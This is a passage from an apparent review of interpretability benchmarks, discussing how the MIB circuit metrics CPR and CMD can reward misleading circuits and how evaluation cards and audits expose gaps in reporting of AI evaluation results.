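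MIB's second track uses activation patching to test whether a method can find where a model represents a concept, such as the digit carried in an addition. A supervised method did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. For example, the supervised method averaged 88% success across layers at locating the answer to easy science questions in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 82% for selected neurons and 70% for selected SAE features.

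MIB has no explanation-based score for circuits, so it can't show whether a faithful circuit also has an accurate description. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing circuit benchmarks test localisation but not explanations of what the components do.

### A leaderboard score of 5.6

Researchers continued to submit methods to MIB in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, a modified gradient method, had the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. The paper could reuse the original MIB results for the other methods, which is one of the main benefits of a fixed benchmark.

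*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) then took first place on the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its method, MAttr, learns an order of importance by optimizing circuits of random sizes to preserve the model's answers.

A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. If the leaderboard score is CPR, which Arora and colleagues call the main metric, 5.6 means that the circuits separate right from wrong answers far more strongly than the full model. This can happen if a circuit leaves out components that favour the wrong answer. Here are two invented methods:

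| Method | Faithfulness up to 10% of connections | At 20% | At 50% | At 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.05 | 1.35 |

Method B has twice the CPR of Method A, even though A reproduces the model's behaviour with 0.1% of its connections and B recovers none of that behaviour until the circuit contains more than 10% of them.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that, in CPR, high values at one circuit size can make up for failures at another, and that large circuits dominate the score. Circuits with at least 20% of the connections account for 80% of the range that CPR covers, and those with up to 1% account for about 1%. CMD penalises overshooting but gives large circuits the same weight as CPR does.

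Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that their method, JuntaLearner, beats MAttr's published circuits on CMD and on two new metrics, which measure how much performance the model loses without the circuit and how much of that loss is specific to the task. The CMD result is more persuasive, because JuntaLearner is trained directly to maximise the performance lost from patching, which gives it an advantage on the new metrics. MAttr has a similar advantage on CPR, since it learns to preserve performance. A claim of "state of the art on MIB" is therefore hard to interpret unless the author names the metric.

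### Records for AI evaluations in general

A benchmark can't specify every choice, so authors still need to record what they did. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary for each general-purpose model. The summary lists the modalities and languages tested, then the benchmark, metric, prompting method and score for each capability and safety test. It also has space for outside risk assessments.

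In the completed card for Qwen3-4B-Base, the metric is "N.A." for six of 11 capability results, and the entries for safety tests and outside assessments are empty. A card makes such gaps visible but can't supply information that the developer never published.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assembles records automatically from existing databases, so authors don't have to fill in another form. The system traces each score through up to five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. It flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that only one party has reported, and scores that may not be comparable. It is separate from the card for XAI metrics that Gipiškis and Kurasova propose.

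Much of this would also suit interpretability results:

| Information | In the general records | Needed for interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | Model and version | Also the layer, and the SAE, feature or circuit |
| Metric | Benchmark, split and scoring rule | Also settings such as the number of features removed |
| Prompts | Prompt template and generation settings | Separate entries for the explainer, the judge and the steered model |
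| Data | Benchmark dataset | Also the corpus, the choice of passages and the number of draws |
| Evaluator | Developer or third party | The same |
| Individual results | Scores for single test items, where available | Scores for single features |
| Intervention | No specific field | Replacement values, steering strength and circuit size |
| Causal assumptions | No specific field | The conditions that the claim depends on |

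The row for individual results is especially promising because Every Eval Ever, one of the databases behind Evaluation Cards, already accepts results for single test items. If researchers treated each feature as an item, the database could store the scores that the interpretability-specific rules omit.

### Better reporting and better research

Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed for reproduction was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of the reproducibility fields and the developers had filled in none.

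These figures probably overstate how much authors leave out, because the databases may omit settings reported in a paper's appendix. The comparison between organisations is more worrying, because only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, and when several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

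In 2019, researchers proposed model cards, an earlier form that covers evaluation results. Reuel and colleagues say that authors have not widely adopted such forms, and the gaps that remain in 2026 suggest that publishing a template isn't enough to change practice. The audit is a single snapshot, so it can't show what a compulsory rule would do. Measuring that would require comparing papers from before and after a conference introduced the rule, ideally alongside papers from a similar conference without one. Otherwise, a general trend towards fuller reporting could look like an effect of the rule.

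Such a study would need separate measures of reporting and research quality. For explanation-based scores, it could count how many papers name the judge model, then rescore their features on new passages and check whether the same ones score highest. A rule could lead every paper to name its judge without making the scores any more repeatable. Similarly, recording every detail of an SCR experiment doesn't make SCR a valid measure.

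Some reporting rules could improve research indirectly. An author who has to report an ICC must score the features at least twice, and may add draws or drop a claim after seeing a low value. A rule that requires only the number of draws puts less pressure on authors to change their methods, because they can comply by reporting a single draw.
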